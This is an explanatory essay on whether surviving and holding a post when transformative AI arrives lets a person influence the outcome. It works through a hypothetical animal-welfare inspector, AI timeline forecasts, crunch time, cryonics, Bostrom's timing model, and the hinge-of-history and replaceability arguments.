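# Whether being alive and involved when transformative AI arrives lets a person influence the outcome

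## What presence and influence mean here

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Some forecasters expect it within a year or two, others around the middle of the century. The prospect has led people to ask what they should do with their lives in the meantime. Some believe the best way to act on their values is to be alive, and in a useful position, when such AI arrives. Others reply that one person's presence rarely decides anything. A third view is that the outcome should and will depend more on collective reflection and institutions than on which individuals are present.

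A 35-year-old slaughterhouse inspector might care more about the treatment of farm animals than about any other public issue. She gives money to a campaign against cages and spends some of her weekends working on it. She has read that AI may soon transform farming, law and much else, and she wonders whether to organise her life around its arrival. That might mean taking unusual care of her health, saving the money she now gives away, or retraining for a job in AI policy. Qureshi (2026), introducing an interview with Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, writes that the window for steering the future could be closing fast if AI systems begin to automate AI research as soon as some researchers expect. But the plan would require sacrifices from her, and the animals now in cages would lose some of her help, so she needs to know what she would gain from it.

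### Four degrees of presence

Presence in the weak sense means being alive when people develop transformative AI, and in the stronger sense it means taking part in developing or governing that AI. The inspector's situation would vary considerably across the range between them.

She might be alive only as a bystander. She would use the new systems or suffer from them, while people elsewhere decided what the systems do to animals. Companies might count her as a customer, but nobody would act differently because of her in particular.

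She can do more if she has a vote, money or an audience, and most adults in democracies have at least a vote. She can fund a campaign or write something that a few thousand farmers read. Her influence then depends on whether other people respond.

A further degree of involvement is working on AI or its regulation. People who do this include researchers at frontier AI companies (those that train the most capable general models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), civil servants who write rules for these companies, and the many people who support both groups. Todd tells Qureshi that this work is open to people without technical training. When 80,000 Hours asked organisations it thinks are impactful what staff they lacked, many named operations, by which he means work like management, accounting and hiring. He adds that people can move into these roles, or into communications or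 policy, within a couple of months. His organisation exists to steer people towards such jobs, and his estimate is an adviser's opinion, not a measured success rate. It also covers only how quickly people can get in, not what they can change once there.

The highest degree is to make the decisions, as can a chief executive who can stop a release, a board member who can dismiss the chief executive, or a minister who can forbid the product. Very few people ever hold such posts, and almost nobody can plan on getting one. The word "insider", for a person who works at a frontier AI company or sits on its board, covers both people who make these decisions and people who don't, since an office manager and a chief executive are both insiders.

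The degrees do not form a strict ranking of influence. A novelist with millions of readers may well have more influence than a junior policy analyst. Influence also depends on career stage. Todd thinks a new graduate and a senior government official should time their efforts differently because their leverage differs so much. The official can act this year, while the graduate may do better to build skills first, if there is time.

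### Five factors

To compare the arguments for and against the inspector's plan it is useful to have one piece of bookkeeping. The formula is this text's own device and has no standing in the literature:

*expected influence = chance of surviving × chance of being in position × chance of still holding the values × counterfactual change made × share of that change that lasts*

Each chance is conditional on those before it. The second is the chance that the inspector is in position given that she is alive, and the third is the chance that she still holds her values given that she is alive and in position. The chances can therefore be multiplied even though they are not independent. The counterfactual change, which can be negative, is measured in whatever unit she cares about, such as animals spared, and averaged over the ways her time in the post might go.

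A person's counterfactual influence is the difference between what happens with them there and what would have happened without them. Suppose the inspector joins a ministry and drafts a clause on the welfare of hens in AI-run barns. If the runner-up for the job would have drafted much the same clause, her counterfactual influence is close to zero, however hard she worked, but if the runner-up was a lobbyist for the egg industry, it may be large. A person's replaceability is the degree to which someone else would have done much the same thing in their place.

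Value drift and lifestyle drift affect different parts of the calculation. The EA Forum wiki defines value drift as change in the values of an individual or a community. (The forum is a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.) Value drift affects the third factor. Lifestyle drift is a change of circumstances that stops a person acting on values they still hold. If the inspector has to leave the ministry to care for a parent, she may be as devoted to hens as ever, but her chance of being in position falls. If she keeps the job but no longer has the energy for a fight, the change she makes is smaller.

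The last factor, the share of a change that lasts, has to weight each change by its size. Suppose she is equally likely to make a change of 10 units, which a successor reverses completely, or a change of 2 units, which stays. The average change is 6 and the unweighted average share is one half. Multiplying them gives a lasting change of 3, but the true average is 1, so the weighted share is one sixth. This correction is likely to matter in practice, because opponents are more likely to take the trouble to undo large changes. The share would be close to one under lock-in, a state in which some values or institutions become so stable that later people can hardly change them.

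The formula counts only what the inspector does by being there. A bequest, a book or a law that she helps to pass in 2026 can still have an effect in 2040 without her. Whether she should organise her life around being there depends on how much that plan would add to what she could do anyway, and how much it would take away.

### Why the factors move together

A job that gives a person more leverage may also change her values, so it can raise the fourth factor while lowering the third. Suppose the inspector joins a frontier AI company because the decisions are made there. Five years later, most of her friends are colleagues, much of her savings is in company shares, and she has learned which objections people there will listen to. She may have come to believe that the company's success is the best thing that could happen to farm animals. She may be right, but her position would make it hard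 for her to judge.

Selection can produce the same pattern without anyone changing their mind. If a company promotes people who agree with its leaders, the people at the top will on average have fewer outside commitments than the people who applied. An estimate that assumes someone will have both the zeal of a 35-year-old campaigner and the authority of a 50-year-old executive may describe a very rare kind of person.

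The product of the factors also depends a good deal on when transformative AI arrives. The longer it takes, the better the inspector's chance of reaching a senior post, but the worse her chances of being alive and wanting the same things by then.

### When transformative AI might arrive

Forecasts published in 2026 run from 2027 to the 2060s, though they define the AI they are predicting differently. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the median dates in June were June 2028 for a "weakly general" AI system and February 2033 for a general one. They later moved to September 2027 and November 2030.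 The slowest of these forecasts comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May. Its median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting, gave 2047.

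Lifland and colleagues define a superhuman AI researcher as roughly the point at which a company would rather have automated researchers alone than the best human team without AI. According to The Decoder, an AI news site, the weaker Metaculus question requires a single system that can do what a typical college graduate does easily and also explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The stronger Metaculus question includes a two-hour Turing test in text, images and audio, under adversarial questioning, and Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* copies its criteria. The Forecasting Research Institute has a stricter definition, which requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. FutureSearch,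 which tracked how individual forecasters changed their minds, admitted that its common definition was "a bit of a stretch" for some of them.

None of these is strictly a forecast of transformative AI, which is defined by its effects on the world. Another question in the same survey comes closer, and the experts' answers to it suggest major change sooner than their AGI forecasts do. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies. On average, the experts gave 35% to an impact like that of electricity, 24% to one like that of agriculture and 11% to one like the rise of humans. That puts their chance of transformative AI by 2040 between 35% and 70%, depending on where one places the industrial revolution on that scale.

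The early dates have moved quickly, and forecasters disagree about them. In April the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought forward Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. The November forecast relies mainly on one report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which estimated that Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), accepts the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), disputes the whole trend, arguing from data on work inside OpenAI and Google that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than benchmarks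 suggest, and that the gap is growing. The recent record still favours the faster forecasters. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters were much too slow, experts were too slow by a smaller margin, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. But 18 months is a short test, and 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of five groups of experts, judged none of their forecasts especially reliable.

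The early dates also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down substantially, which matters for the inspector because delay is one of the main things a person with influence might try to bring about. The AI Futures Project explained in August that it forecasts what will happen if AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, without government intervention to slow it down. The November post likewise assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown.

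Mowshowitz separates several events that people call by the same name, including the point at which AI has taken over AI research and a "point of no return", after which human decisions no longer change how things turn out. To have any influence, a person has to be present before the point of no return, which may not be when a given capability arrives. For some jobs, they may have to be there even earlier. The milestone that Lifland and colleagues use only compares automated researchers alone with the best human team without AI, so a company that reached it might well keep its human researchers. But it would probably depend on them less, and someone who planned to exert influence from the laboratory could find that refusing to do the work no longer counted for much.

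If the decisive period is 2027, the inspector will be 36. She will almost certainly be alive and will probably care about the same things, so her influence will depend almost entirely on which positions she can reach within months. If it is 2050, she will be 59 and will have had time to become a senior official, but her values may also have changed. At the experts' three-in-four date she will be 74, and only around then does guarding her health begin to make a large difference to her overall chance of influencing the outcome. A plan that works for only one of these dates is fragile. Todd, whose scenarios range from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades, tells Qureshi that not everyone needs to bet on the shortest timeline.

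### Which factor each position disputes

People who favour being there think the first two factors, being alive and being involved, get too little attention. Someone who dies in 2035, or who spends the decisive years in an unrelated job, will have little or no influence whatever their convictions, and people can improve their chances on both factors with effort. This position assumes that the last two factors are large enough to justify that effort.

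Sceptics about individual presence argue that replaceability makes the fourth factor, counterfactual change, so small for almost everyone that improving the first three is wasted effort. They can accept that the inspector will survive, get the job and keep her convictions, and still say that competition, law and her colleagues would have produced nearly the same result without her.

People who trust reflection, the process of revising one's values in light of argument and knowledge, mainly dispute the last factor. If societies keep revising their values after transformative AI arrives, little of what one insider wrote into the early rules will survive, which they think is right. Some would build this revision into the technology by giving a powerful AI the aim of following people's extrapolated volition, meaning what they would want if they knew more and had thought longer. If that worked,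 the inspector's considered wishes would count whether or not she had ever worked on AI.

They also object to the third factor. The formula measures everything against the values the inspector holds at 35, so it counts any change in them as a loss. The EA Forum entry says value drift can be desirable, since people may grow wiser with time, but adds that some people might recoil on learning that their future self had moved to the opposite end of the political spectrum. Someone who expects reflection to improve her values would replace "still holding the values" with "holding the values she would endorse on reflection", and then a career that changed her mind might raise the factor.

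## The case for being there

The case for organising a life around the arrival of transformative AI depends on all four of the following claims. First, the arrival is a rare time when the same effort changes more than it would earlier or later. Second, decisions will come fast, and the people who happen to be there will make them. Third, nobody else will pursue exactly the same values as a given person. Fourth, a dead person cannot adapt a plan to unforeseen events.

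A person can have more influence by acting before others have made choices that are hard to reverse. If a ministry decides in 2028 that AI systems running barns must monitor hens for signs of distress, manufacturers will build the sensors in. Ten years later, the same rule would mean refitting thousands of buildings over their owners' objections. A slaughterhouse inspector might therefore achieve more with a month's work before the first rule than with a year's work after it. This holds only if early choices do constrain later ones.

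Speed matters because it changes whom decision-makers consult. A ministry that takes two years over a regulation will publish a draft and read the responses, so the inspector can comment from home. Officials who have a weekend to decide will ring people they already know. A competent person in the next office may then have more influence than a much better expert who hears about the decision after it is made. On this reasoning, being alive gains the inspector very little unless she is also someone the officials would ring.

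Her colleagues in the ministry might be conscientious but never have thought about hens. Even another animal advocate might want to ban new barns, while she wants better conditions in all barns. Under time pressure people drop concerns that nobody present insists on, and she would be there to insist on hers. This argument is most plausible for someone with unusual values, since plenty of others will defend the common ones. But such a person also has fewer allies and probably a worse chance of getting the post.

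The dead cannot redirect their bequests. Suppose the inspector leaves her savings to a campaign against cages, and by 2035 farmers have given up cages because AI-managed barns can pack the birds more tightly without them. If she were alive, she could move the money within a week. Trustees could do it too, if she had given them enough discretion, but they would be using their judgement instead of hers. On this argument, being alive matters more the harder it is to predict how AI will develop.

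### The altruist's reason to stay alive

The philosopher William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, gave an early version of the argument in *The rules of effective altruism. Rule #1* (2013). The rule is "don't die", and his example was hang-gliding. Each trip carries a 1 in 125,000 chance of death. For someone who expects to live another 50 years, that is an expected loss of 210 minutes of life, and an egoist might reasonably decide that the fun is worth it. But if an altruist died, other people would also lose the help she was going to give them.

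The size of this further loss depends on what her help would have achieved. Suppose her future donations would save 100 people, each of whom would live another 50 years. One flight then takes about two weeks of expected life from them in total, on top of the three and a half hours she loses herself. If other donors would have stepped in after her death, the two weeks shrink towards zero. By the same arithmetic, some risks are worth taking. A general anaesthetic carries about 10 micromorts, and an operation that made her even 0.002% more productive for the rest of her life would be worth that risk.

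In *Effective Altruism and Cryonics* (2013), Aron Vallinder reported MacAskill as claiming that altruists have much greater incentives than egoists to stay alive. Uri Katz disagreed in a comment on the post. He argued that an egoist can care about his own happiness as much as an altruist cares about her goals, and that his death ends all chance of happiness, whereas other people can take over an altruist's work. An altruist may even have reason to sacrifice her life, if that would do more good than living on. MacAskill and Katz may both be right, since MacAskill is counting the lives at stake and Katz is asking how much each person has to lose by their own standards. But Katz's point about other people taking over is a serious problem for anyone who uses MacAskill's claim to justify being there, because an altruist has an extra reason to stay alive only to the extent that others would not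 do her work.

### Crunch time

Hang-gliding has no deadline, but when people apply the argument to AI, they add the idea of "crunch time", a short period before companies deploy the decisive systems when work counts for more than at any other time. *Slowing AI*, a brief post on the subject, treats this as a common claim that still needs a reason, and raises the question of what is different near the end.

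Eli Tyre's *How do we prepare for final crunch time?* (2021) takes up the claim that most work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend, will happen in the last few months or years before transformative AI arrives. Until then, researchers lack the systems they most need to study. Once they have powerful systems similar in design to the transformative ones, they can test an approach, see it fail and try another instead of relying on theory. For this to matter, they need access to the most advanced systems and positions from which they can get their results into the systems that companies deploy.

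Tyre advised people to prepare as if for an exam, by learning the relevant fields beforehand, finding out by experiment how much rest makes them most productive, and practising picking up new AI tools quickly. Tyre also suggested spending a week or a month each year working with no regard to cost, to learn how to do it, and said people should expect the strain of being among a few hundred on whom everything seems to depend. One commenter described a plan at the research group AI Impacts, never carried out, for "fire drills" in which staff would pretend for a day or a week that a company had just announced a system able to pass for human.

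Tyre's wording leaves room for doubt about whether any particular person has to be there. Tyre writes that the people to equip for the crucial period "might be us, or our successors, or both". Someone who expects successors can train them and get them access. Another commenter expected outsiders to join at the last minute, as the firm BioNTech did when it switched from cancer research to a Covid vaccine. If that happens, many more people will work in the final period than planned for it, and each will be easier to replace. Tyre was also writing when researchers had few powerful systems to experiment on. They now have much more capable ones, and according to the fastest forecasts, the final period has started or soon will.

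In 2026, people who work on AI policy made a similar argument about careers. In an ordinary career, influence builds fairly steadily over thirty years or more, so it makes sense to spend the early years on qualifications. Near the arrival of superintelligence, a handful of short windows may account for most of what a person achieves, and nobody can reliably predict when they will open. Proponents compare this to March 2020. Some of the people who mattered then had spent years planning for a pandemic, while others had not specifically prepared but were well placed and reacted quickly. On this view, a six-year doctorate is a poor choice, and it is better to prepare broadly, stay close to where the windows may open and keep enough slack to act.

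Unpredictable windows of opportunity do not by themselves make a year of presence more valuable. Suppose a person has thirty working years and half of everything she will achieve depends on one of them, with each year equally likely to be the one. Losing a year to illness would then reduce her lifetime's effect by one thirtieth on average, the same as if her influence built up evenly. The windows make her lifetime's effect less predictable without changing its average. They do make it more valuable to be able to notice that a window has opened and drop everything else. The inspector might gain more from six months' savings and a few acquaintances at the ministry than from a post that keeps her busy all year. *Taking AI risk seriously*, a write-up of conversations with the researcher Andrew Critch, likewise recommends getting psychologically ready for dramatic change, partly to be able to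 take sudden opportunities.

The hard part may be noticing that crunch time has begun. A company can keep the key facts to itself, and the important decisions may be scattered over many years and offices, with no single period that counts as crunch time. One of Tyre's readers asked who would declare it and on what evidence, and feared that people would spend much of the available time arguing about whether it had begun.

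### Cryonics as a test case

Cryonics is the practice of preserving people's bodies or brains after legal death in the hope that later technology can revive them. Story (2024) reports in *Cryonics* that hundreds of people are already in storage, that thousands more intend to join them, and that customers usually use life insurance to cover the price of $80,000 or more. If being present when transformative AI arrives is as valuable as its advocates think, an altruist who might die before then should at least consider signing up.

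Vallinder thought cryonics should make sense for an altruist, provided she expects to be more of an effective altruist than the average person alive when she wakes. She might then have thousands of years to do good, which could outweigh the cost even if the procedure probably fails. He reasoned that if cryonics is worth the cost for an egoist, it should be for an altruist too. He granted that the altruist faces more uncertainty than the egoist, since her skills and resources might be useless in a very different world, and that if cryonics became fashionable among effective altruists, it could damage their movement's reputation.

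Even so, it is doubtful that the egoist's case for revival also applies to an altruist. An egoist can count every pleasant year after revival as a gain, but an altruist who is considering only the good she can do for others has to ask what would change because of her, and she might live a thousand pleasant years without making any difference to them.

Commenters on Vallinder's post raised the possibility that an altruist could instead pass her values on to people who will be alive at the time. One was inclined to agree that this might do more good, but wondered how long it would take, as each follower recruited others, for the values to become quite different from the original. The same could happen within a single very long life. This commenter accepted that most people are replaceable, but still thought cryonics might be worthwhile for a few of the most brilliant altruists. Another argued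 that people who believe the next hundred years are crucial should be more reluctant to pay for cryonics, since much of the future's course may be fixed before anyone revives them. Katz guessed that Isaac Newton, woken today, could not write even one publishable paper. He thought a revived altruist could contribute only if altruism had died out as an idea and she somehow brought it back.

The odds of revival are uncertain, but they are not the main problem. In surveys by researchers who favour brain preservation, the median neuroscientist gave a 40% chance that a well-preserved brain would retain its long-term memories, and doctors typically gave a 25% chance that anyone could ever revive a patient preserved in this way. Both estimates assume good preservation. A customer may die far from the preservation team, the organisation storing her may go bankrupt, and people in the future may not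 care to wake her. Even without these risks, a 25% chance at a price of $80,000 works out at $320,000 per revival.

The order of events matters more for the inspector. Reviving someone from a preserved brain would require technology far beyond today's medicine, and advanced AI is one of the likelier ways of getting it. If that is how it happens, she will be revived only after AI arrives. Suppose she dies in 2035, other people make the decisive choices in 2045 while she is in storage, and doctors wake her in 2070. In terms of the five factors, preservation raises her chance of surviving but lowers, in the same proportion, her chance of being in position if she survives, so the product doesn't change. Preservation could help her influence the outcome only if revival came before the point of no return, or if important decisions remained open long after AI arrived.

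In that case she would have to start again without a job or contacts, and her skills would be decades out of date. Other people would also control the conditions in which she woke. Story describes "trap situations", in which a person's life will never again be worth living and she cannot end it. Researchers might be experimenting on her, for instance, or the company that runs her virtual world might not let profitable residents leave. Story presents these situations as an objection to the standard self-interested argument for cryonics, which goes back to Robert Ettinger in the 1960s. Ettinger reasoned that the customer has nothing to lose, since at worst she will be as dead as she would have been anyway.

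Story's other objection is more relevant to influence. Waking up in the distant future would probably be a transformative experience, one that changes a person's core preferences and goals, as having a first child often does. Story concludes that people today cannot easily judge whether revival would be good for them. The inspector might also wake up no longer caring about hens.

It is hard to know how many people who defend cryonics on altruistic grounds simply want to live. A commenter on Vallinder's post suggested asking other altruists whether they would pay for one's subscription, and treating a refusal as good evidence that one should not pay for it oneself. A participant in the forum discussion *Is there a hedonistic utilitarian case for Cryonics?* noted that some people gave altruistic reasons for buying cryonics for themselves, but had yet to find one who had bought it for somebody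 else, and thought self-interest was the more likely explanation. Others replied that donors had paid for at least two people, and that choosing preservation for someone else raises problems of consent.

These replies weaken the accusation, but they do not save the altruistic argument. Someone who wants there to be effective people in the future would do better to pay for whoever is doing the best work and has not signed up, and they are unlikely to be that person themselves. The most ambitious exception in the discussion was an imaginary altruist who expects to return as software, form a coalition of copies and control a large part of the economy. He would devote these resources to the cause society had chosen after long and careful thought. He would have influence, but he would be using it to carry out a decision other people had already made.

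### Wanting to live and wanting to make a difference

People can want to survive until transformative AI arrives for reasons other than influencing it. It might cure the diseases that would otherwise kill them, or they may want more life. But someone who wants to survive only to improve the outcome should be content to miss AI's arrival if things would go equally well without her. In a 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said that caring about personally making the difference is quite contrary to what effective altruism is about, and compared it to pushing a paramedic aside to perform the rescue oneself.

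In daily life the two motives recommend much the same things, such as not smoking and not hang-gliding. They come apart over how soon AI should arrive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has worked out what the wish to live implies about that. In the simplest model of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the choice is between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, people have on average about 40 years left. With it, Bostrom assumes, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone immediately, launching raises life expectancy when

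*(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, and hence when x < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%*

So a person who cared only about expected years of life should accept a 90% risk of human extinction. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40, the highest acceptable risk would be one third.

The limit also depends on what would happen otherwise. Suppose a person had a 25% chance of reaching the same 1,400 years through brain preservation even if nobody launched superintelligence. The right-hand side of the inequality would rise from 40 to 390, and the limit would fall to about 72%. The survey figure of 25% is too high for this purpose, but the calculation shows that a credible alternative to dying would make people less willing to accept the risk. Bostrom makes a related point about anti-ageing medicine. If people became confident that effective treatments were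 coming, they might do better to wait as long as 50 years for safer AI, since most of them would still be alive.

Bostrom's later models compare possible deployment dates, rather than only now and never. Waiting gives safety research time to lower the risk, but people keep dying of other causes in the meantime. The best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety progress is slow. When Bostrom lets the rate of safety progress vary, the best plan in many settings is to reach the capability quickly and then pause before full deployment, often for some months or a few years. Like Tyre, he expects researchers to learn fastest once they can study the real system.

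All of this counts only people who are alive today. Bostrom leaves possible future generations for later work. He notes, though, that his 2003 paper found that on a view that includes future generations, even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. He also sets aside "arcane" considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds. He warns that the models do not on their own imply any policy, because nobody fully controls the date and an attempt to pause could backfire, for example by driving the work into secret programmes.

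In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström argues that such caveats are not enough. He calls the restriction to existing people "a kind of deniability clause", which would let Bostrom disown a reckless conclusion as the mere output of a calculation. Häggström cares about future generations, and he thinks most people would find it absurd to say what chance of being killed in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000. He also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. In his view, at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Häggström is 58, so by Bostrom's reasoning he has more to gain from an early launch than most people.

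The charge of deniability is somewhat unfair, since Bostrom states the restriction at the outset and keeps to it. He also allows for people who would refuse a coin toss between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once, and finds that this lengthens the best delay only somewhat. The objection about consent is harder to answer, because a launch might raise average life expectancy and still expose billions of people to a risk they would have refused.

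Bostrom mentions influence in a footnote, alongside glory and profit, as an idiosyncratic reason some people might have for accelerating AI. Wanting influence can just as easily be a reason for delay. The inspector's own survival gives her some reason to favour an early launch, and that reason will grow stronger as she ages. If she wants to influence the outcome, she should hope that AI arrives after she has reached a useful post and before she retires. But if a launch in 2060 would be better for hens, she should prefer it for their sake, even though she would be 69 and might have no part in it.

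## The case that one person's presence changes little

A person could stay healthy, keep some savings available, get to know government officials and still change nothing. Sceptics think this is the most likely outcome for almost anyone. Some doubt that one person can steer events on the scale of a civilisation. Others point out that when a job does matter, someone else would usually have done it nearly as well. A few believe that nobody, in any job, can do much more than speed up or delay AI.

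### A thousand years' notice

The economist Robin Hanson makes the general case in *Future Influence Is Hard*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He imagines someone living a thousand years ago who roughly knows where civilisation is heading, including that an industrial revolution will probably come within a few millennia. She could still do very little to change the course of events. She might slightly improve the prospects of her family, or perhaps her nation, but most of what she could do would affect only the next few years or decades. Hanson thinks the same was true at almost every time and place in history.

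Hanson concludes that either individuals have always been able to influence the distant future a great deal, which the example makes hard to believe, or the present is very unusual. The second claim needs a concrete argument. He notes that political activists call an election the most important in a generation far more often than once a generation. Futurists make a much bigger claim, that people alive today can substantially influence the entire future of the universe.

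Hanson adds that long-term influence nearly always has to pass through the events in between. In his book *The Age of Em* he predicted what society would be like if "ems", software emulations of human brains, were the first machines able to replace almost all human labour. The physicist Max Tegmark objected in a podcast interview that this age would last only about two years by the outside world's clocks, while the universe has billions of years to go, so people should work on making what comes after it go well. Hanson replies that someone who can't think of a way to influence the age of em is even less likely to influence the ages after it. In the same way, the inspector is unlikely to secure good treatment for animals in the year 3000 unless she can name a change she would make in the 2030s that might lead to it.

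Hanson thinks people overestimate their influence because talking about the future is a way of showing what they value. He says groups that discuss the long term spend most of their time on which outcomes they would like, and much less on how to bring them about. He gives no data for this, and a person can enjoy displaying her values and still be right about her influence. But the inspector could check her own plan by asking whether she has thought as hard about who would have to do what as about how good the result would be.

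He concludes only that an individual's influence is "most likely quite minor", and he recommends working out which scenarios are most likely and aiming for small variations on them. If AI-managed barns are likely, for example, the inspector would give up on abolishing farming and try to get lameness added to the list of things the software must report.

Hanson's example is a weaker objection to the inspector's plan than it might seem, because his medieval forecaster lived some eight centuries before the industrial revolution, whereas the case for presence is about people who are alive when the great change happens. A member of Parliament in 1800 could act against child labour in factories in ways that nobody could in the year 1000. Hanson says most of a person's influence falls within a few decades, and most current forecasts put transformative AI within that range. His argument is stronger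 against the further claim that a person who influenced AI's arrival would influence everything that follows. People who make that claim usually rely on lock-in.

### The hinge of history

The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that "we live during the hinge of history". MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, defines how influential a time is by how much expected good a person can do by spending a unit of resources directly at that time rather than investing it for later. Influence in this sense depends partly on knowledge, so if a hunter-gatherer had the chance to shape the whole human future but could not have known it, his time was pivotal but not influential. MacAskill tests the claim that people today are among the very most influential of the astronomical number who will ever live.

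He begins with the prior, the probability to give the claim before looking at any particular evidence for it. Here he relies on the self-sampling assumption, which tells a person to reason as if she were a random pick from everyone who will ever live. If people settled just 0.1% of the stars in the Milky Way, there could be a trillion trillion people to come. Her chance of being among the million most influential would then be

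*10⁶ / 10²⁴ = 10⁻¹⁸, or one in a million trillion*

This is about as likely as dealing three royal flushes in a row. If only a hundred trillion people are still to come, the chance is one in a hundred million. Raising that to even 10% would take evidence that favoured the claim by a factor of about 10 million. MacAskill compares this with a randomised trial that just reaches statistical significance, which typically gives a factor of around 3. The arguments that AI or extinction risk makes this century decisive are informal and mostly concern future events, so he doubts they deserve much more weight than such a trial.

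MacAskill finds the claim that we live at the most important moment in history "fishy". People who reach this conclusion should suspect their reasoning, just as someone who deals a pack of cards in perfect order should suspect that nobody shuffled it. As an example of how easily people make this mistake, he cites Li Si, a philosopher in ancient China who told his ruler that the chance to unify the country was "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

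In his other argument, MacAskill extrapolates from the past. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and that slavery was natural. If he had wanted to do good, he would have done more by passing his money on to people today than by spending it himself. Even in 1970, nobody had worked out that a nuclear war might cause a nuclear winter. If influence has grown with knowledge, and knowledge is still growing, people in the future should be more influential than people now. Money invested at a real return of 5% would also grow about 17,000-fold over 200 years. He concludes that altruists should generally invest for later.

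He accepts some evidence on the other side. Humanity lives on a single planet, so one disaster could end it, any given sum is a larger share of the world's resources than it would be in an interstellar civilisation, and one person can reach almost everyone at once. Economic growth is also unusually fast, which he considers the strongest argument that the present is special. It can't continue for long, because after 10,000 years at 2% a year, the economy would reach 10¹⁹ times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. If critical technologies decide the future, a period of rapid invention is a likely time to find one. But the same would be true of the next few centuries, and rapid change makes long-term plans harder to carry out. He thinks the most influential people may well live within the next few thousand years, but he doesn't think they are likely to be alive now.

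Critics have mostly attacked the prior. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested one that gives earlier people a better chance of being the most influential. MacAskill answered that its results depend heavily on which group of people one counts, and that it would have predicted that the most influential people were very likely in the past. Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects that MacAskill built a vast future into the claim. Parfit and others think the present is critical largely because humanity might not survive it. If the size of the future is uncertain, the prior has to average over the possibilities, including the short ones. Let *N* be the number of people now alive or still to come, in millions. The chance of being among the top million is then the expected value of 1/*N*, which can be very different from 1 divided by the expected value of *N*. Suppose humanity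 has a 10% chance of ending with the people alive today, whom Mogensen counts as 7.7 billion. That possibility alone contributes

*0.1 × 1/7,700 = 1 in 77,000*

which is thirteen orders of magnitude higher than one in a million trillion.

One in 77,000 is still a small chance, but most of the remaining improbability comes from being one particular person among 7.7 billion, and ordinary facts about someone's job can overcome that improbability. Unlike the inspector, the chief executive of a frontier AI company has good reason to think she is among the million most influential people alive. MacAskill notes that a farmer in the Central African Republic can't take advantage of the present's opportunities, however influential the present may be.

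Mogensen also disputes the extrapolation from the past. A person deciding whether to spend or invest needs to know which does more good now. If the value of both has risen equally since 1600, the upward trend gives no reason to wait. He finds it unclear what counts as investing, because MacAskill includes time spent increasing the number of altruists but seems to treat lasting changes in a society's values as direct spending.

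The astronomical prior matters less for the inspector because she is comparing only the years she might live through. If she has forty of them and one will matter most, her prior for any given year is one in forty, and a good forecast could easily change that. MacAskill accepts that the relevant comparison is with times to which people can pass resources, but he still thinks now is unlikely to be the best time in the next thousand years. In 2020 he could object that the case for an AI turning point lacked trend data. Researchers have since measured how fast AI is improving, which helps predict when transformative AI will arrive but not whether choices made then will last.

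### The next candidate for the job

Someone can hold an important post at a decisive time and still add little, because another person would have done the work. *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill, 2013) gives the example of Sophie, a charity doctor who saves ten lives a week. If she had turned down the job, the charity would have hired someone slightly less efficient, who would have saved nine, so the difference she makes is one life a week.

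Suppose the inspector joins the ministry and persuades 110 farms a year to improve conditions for their hens, and the next candidate would have persuaded 100. Her contribution is ten farms a year, because the other 100 would have improved without her. If she persuades only 95, her contribution is minus five, though she will see 95 farms improve and may feel that she has done a lot of good.

MacAskill used this argument to recommend well-paid jobs and large donations. If Sophie didn't become a philanthropist, someone else would be very unlikely to become one in her place. The inspector earns much less than the people he had in mind, but she already gives money to a campaign against cages. If she stops giving in order to retrain, the campaign probably won't find another donor to replace her. If her gifts had been improving fifteen farms a year, she would lose more than she gained by moving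 to the ministry.

80,000 Hours, which popularised the replaceability argument, later thought it had overstated the case. In *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015), it apologised for having sometimes suggested that a person's direct impact is typically near zero, which may have put people off valuable jobs. Replaceability shows that a person's true impact is smaller than it appears, but not how much smaller, and half of a large impact is still large. Employers often told 80,000 Hours that they found it hard to hire, so the best candidate may be much better than the next. It advised job seekers to ask employers what they would do if they couldn't hire them.

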